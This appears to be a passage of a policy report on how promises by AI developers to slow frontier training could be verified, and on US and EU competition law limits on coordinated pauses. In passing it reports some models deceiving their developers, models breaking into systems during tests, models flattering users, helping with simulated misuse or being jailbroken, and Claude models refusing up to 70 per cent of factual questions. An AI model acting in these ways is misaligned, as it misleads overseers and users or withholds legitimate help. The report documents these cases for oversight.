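Amodei proposed embedded evaluators partly to make such promises verifiable. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment, under which the evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei expects them to work "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

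An evaluator with an employee's access could read the training schedule, notice a run that began early, and ask engineers what it was for. But the evaluator would probably miss work that a small team hid or that took place at a data centre outside the agreement.

OpenAI made the same commitment soon after Anthropic, and both companies have let evaluators in. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its report on the speed of Anthropic's research came out a week later, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also left before November, so it can't confirm from this visit that the original start date passed without a training run.

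thezvi blames the limits on access largely on trade secrets. Even a company with no misconduct to hide has methods that its rivals would like to copy, and protecting them from an evaluator is expensive and inconvenient.

Karpf mainly objects that the evaluators lack independence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to admit supervisors. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He expects them to apply for the company's engineering jobs if they earn a fifth of what its engineers do, and expects the money to come from people with a stake in the company if they earn as much. This is a prediction, not yet an observed failure, but Anthropic can already end an evaluator's access whenever it likes. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having an outside body assign them would reduce both problems.

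### Fingerprints and compute records

A model fingerprint, a short code that a developer files with an auditor, would expose one obvious way to cheat on a waiting period. If a developer filed the fingerprint of an unfinished model to start the wait early and then kept training it, the finished model would no longer match the fingerprint. Filing late would gain the developer nothing if the wait starts on the filing date.

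A model's filed fingerprint proves only that the model existed by a certain date. It doesn't show what the developer used the model for, and a model the developer never filed has no fingerprint to check. To find unfiled models, an auditor would also have to pick models running on the developer's machines and check that each one matched a filed fingerprint.

The same method works for documents, and could have settled the question about Anthropic's November date. A company can publish the code of its training schedule and release the schedule months later. Anyone can then recalculate the code and confirm that the company has not rewritten the schedule. An auditor would accept only one schedule for each run, so that a company could not publish codes for several and later reveal the most flattering one.

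Compute records are better for detecting a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips for weeks. When a developer rents its chips, the supplier has its own records of how many chips it delivered and how much power they drew. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact check. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. An inspector would pick some chips at random, rerun a short part of the recorded training, and see whether it produced the same weights.

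Checking a fairly small sample of chips can be enough to detect a secret run. If the run used 5 per cent of a company's chips, 60 chips chosen at random would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95 per cent. A run that small would also progress slowly, getting about as much computing in six weeks as the whole fleet provides in two days. But the inspector needs a complete list of chips, and a company that rented extra ones through another firm could leave them off it.

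Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than pretraining because much of it consists of a model generating answers, as it also does when serving customers. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be similarly hard to check from compute records because it allows safety research, so an inspector would have to read what the staff asked the model to do. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is allowed, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will log the work or publish the log.

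### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports can show that a company was not following its own rules, for example by running agents without the monitoring it had promised. They don't reveal an early training run that goes smoothly or an accident the company fails to notice. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways. The break-ins during Irregular's tests injured nobody, so the law might not have required a report.

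Anthropic's position on such rules has shifted. Tech Trenches reports that a draft federal bill the company promoted in October would have overridden state rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise that part. Thezvi reports that Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Whistleblowers can reveal broken promises that leave no public trace. For instance, insiders told reporters that OpenAI had not given its safety team the compute it had promised. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who work on serious risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

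A secret training run would need many people, which makes a leak more likely. If 50 engineers knew about it and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. But the chances are not independent, because the engineers may all own shares in the company or agree with it that the run is justified. A report might also arrive months after the run had finished.

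### What rivals already tell each other

Six companies exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works, so outsiders can't tell how quickly members warn one another. In the published accounts of the Irregular accidents, Irregular itself passed the warning to the other developers.

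In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models in most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or weapons. Every model except o3 also sometimes flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

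OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they gave few false answers. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at protecting confidential instructions but somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3.

Each company published a result unflattering to its own models, which suggests that mutual testing can be more than a courtesy. But as Felstead points out, the tests covered only models that were already public. Neither company learned about the other's unreleased models or training plans, which it would need to know about to verify a pause.

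By September 2026 the contacts had widened. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

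CNA (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

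These deadlines are close, so outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies meet them. But a company could hire its auditor on time and then show it very little. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could end up with six different minimums.

The "Paris call for AI safety and security" followed in November. BetaKit reports that ten AI companies signed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, as did the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that go wrong, disclose their models' abilities and risks, and develop common technical standards. Google and Meta have not signed, nor have the American and Chinese governments.

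The table sets these promises beside California's law.

| Commitment | What a company must do | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded-evaluator pledges (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Give outsiders continuing access | The evaluators, for as long as the company admits them | Reputation |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, hire an auditor, form a board committee | The auditor it hires and its own board | No legal penalty |
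| Paris call | Allow some testing, give warnings, shut down failing systems | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | California officials | Up to $1 million per violation |

A broken voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if the company claims to have kept it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies that misled customers about their privacy policies, and could try to do the same over misleading safety claims. Investors in a listed company can also sue if it misleads them. But none of the commitments in the table requires a developer to slow down, so even perfect compliance would not reassure a rival considering a pause.

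### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

The companies could write a stronger agreement, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally condemn deals between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to delay products may look like a restriction of output.

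Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies these rules to Alaga and Schuett's four ways of organising a coordinated pause.

| How developers pause | Felstead's assessment under US law |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | Considerable risk that a court will treat it as a restriction of output |
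| Each signs up with the same auditor and stops if another developer's model fails | Still risky, but independence and objective tests support an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires them to pause | Lawful |

Felstead thinks OpenAI's charter could also raise competition law problems. OpenAI can lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it has promised to help the rival project as well, and the project would presumably have to consent to that help.

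Even under the rule of reason, a safety purpose may not make an agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price because, the society argued, cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers could argue that safety is part of a product's quality, which competition law values. They would then have to show that a slowdown gave customers better products, not only that it reduced the risk to everyone else.

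The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe would be legally safer, because American courts don't treat unspoken coordination as an agreement. But firms in an assurance problem need to convince each other that they will hold back, and their conversations about it could become evidence of an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers, alleging an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies largely coordinated on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument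 that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The claim looks hard to prove, because the endorsements set no dates or limits and the companies kept releasing models that autumn. The talks Lehane described might interest the plaintiffs' lawyers, but companies can discuss safety without agreeing to slow down. Still, private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against such talks even if they expect the company to win.

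### What rivals can share more safely

In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could usually share technical information about cyber attacks without breaking competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests AI developers could share model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques in much the same way. Discussing unreleased capabilities, spending on training, release dates and the pace of research carries more risk because these topics concern how the companies compete.

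To check that a rival has paused, a developer would need much of the information that is riskier to share. An independent auditor could reduce this problem by collecting each company's training schedule in confidence and telling the others only whether that company had complied. Companies planning a merger use similar arrangements to keep sensitive data away from the staff who set prices. Using an auditor protects the exchange of information, but the promise to pause could itself still be unlawful.

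Sharing can also cause problems if it excludes others. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to Mythos to find security flaws in critical systems. According to an analysis in the journal ProMarket, such exclusive access could breach the Sherman Act.

### Guidance, exemptions and government supervision

American companies have had no general guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines. The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued nothing by July, aicentral reports.

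In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work with its rivals. The companies may have been talking about different kinds of coordination, since sharing test results needs much less legal protection than agreeing to slow development.

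FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

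Most of the competition specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the contributors in its summary. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for rules that restrict competition.

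Such a letter would state only the department's own intentions. Customers and state governments could still sue, although a court might find the letter's reasoning persuasive. Congress could offer stronger protection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing laws protect such agreements only in part. The main law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, makes courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages. But it was written for companies that do research together, while a pause would be an agreement to do less research.

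In a government-run process, public officials would make the decision. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical equipment supplies during the pandemic. Officials would attend the discussions and could end the agreement, but they would need enough expertise to notice if the companies were using it to protect their profits. A law requiring every developer to wait would be simpler, because companies would not have to agree on anything with their rivals.

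### European law

EU law applies separately to any agreement that affects the European market, wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites the European Commission's case against German carmakers as a precedent. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The decision established that rivals can form an illegal cartel by limiting technical development, even without fixing prices.

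The comparison has an important weakness, because the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas AI developers would be slowing down to reduce harm. Under EU law, companies can defend a restrictive agreement if they prove that it meets four conditions: it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. A short pause that ended after an agreed test would fit these conditions better than an open-ended one.

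The Commission's 2023 guidelines also explain how competitors can agree on environmental and social standards. They favour standards that any company can join and that leave each one free to do more. A common safety test could follow this pattern fairly easily, but a common limit on capability would be harder to defend because it would stop companies from offering a better product.

### Who would profit from a slowdown

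In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Ferguson fears that regulation would keep out new competitors while an exemption would let existing companies stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected to rules written by a few large companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, but it later signed the Paris call with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't oppose every joint commitment.

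Established developers could gain from slowing down together. Yeni Şafak cites data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices that summer and autumn. If no rival released a better model for a year, each company could sell its current models for longer, spend less on training new ones, and face less pressure to cut prices again. Google could profit both from its own models and from its stake in Anthropic.

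The reply is that a slowdown would also expose the companies to competitors outside the agreement. According to Epoch AI, open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Open models also handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026. Customers could switch to them if the leading companies stopped improving their models or raised prices. Competition from outsiders would make a cartel less profitable, but the slowdown would also do less for safety as those outsiders caught up.

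Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so smaller companies could catch up without meeting its requirements. Tech Trenches objects that a company would face the full cost of complying as soon as it reached the frontier, with much less money to pay for it. Exempting newcomers for longer would protect competition better, but some would then be exempt just as their models became dangerous.

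The terms of an agreement would be some evidence of its purpose. Developers that mainly wanted safety could accept a limit on training that expired on a fixed date, let an independent body check compliance, and keep setting their own prices. If prices stopped falling while the limit was in force, regulators would have a reason to investigate, although a chip shortage could also keep prices from falling.
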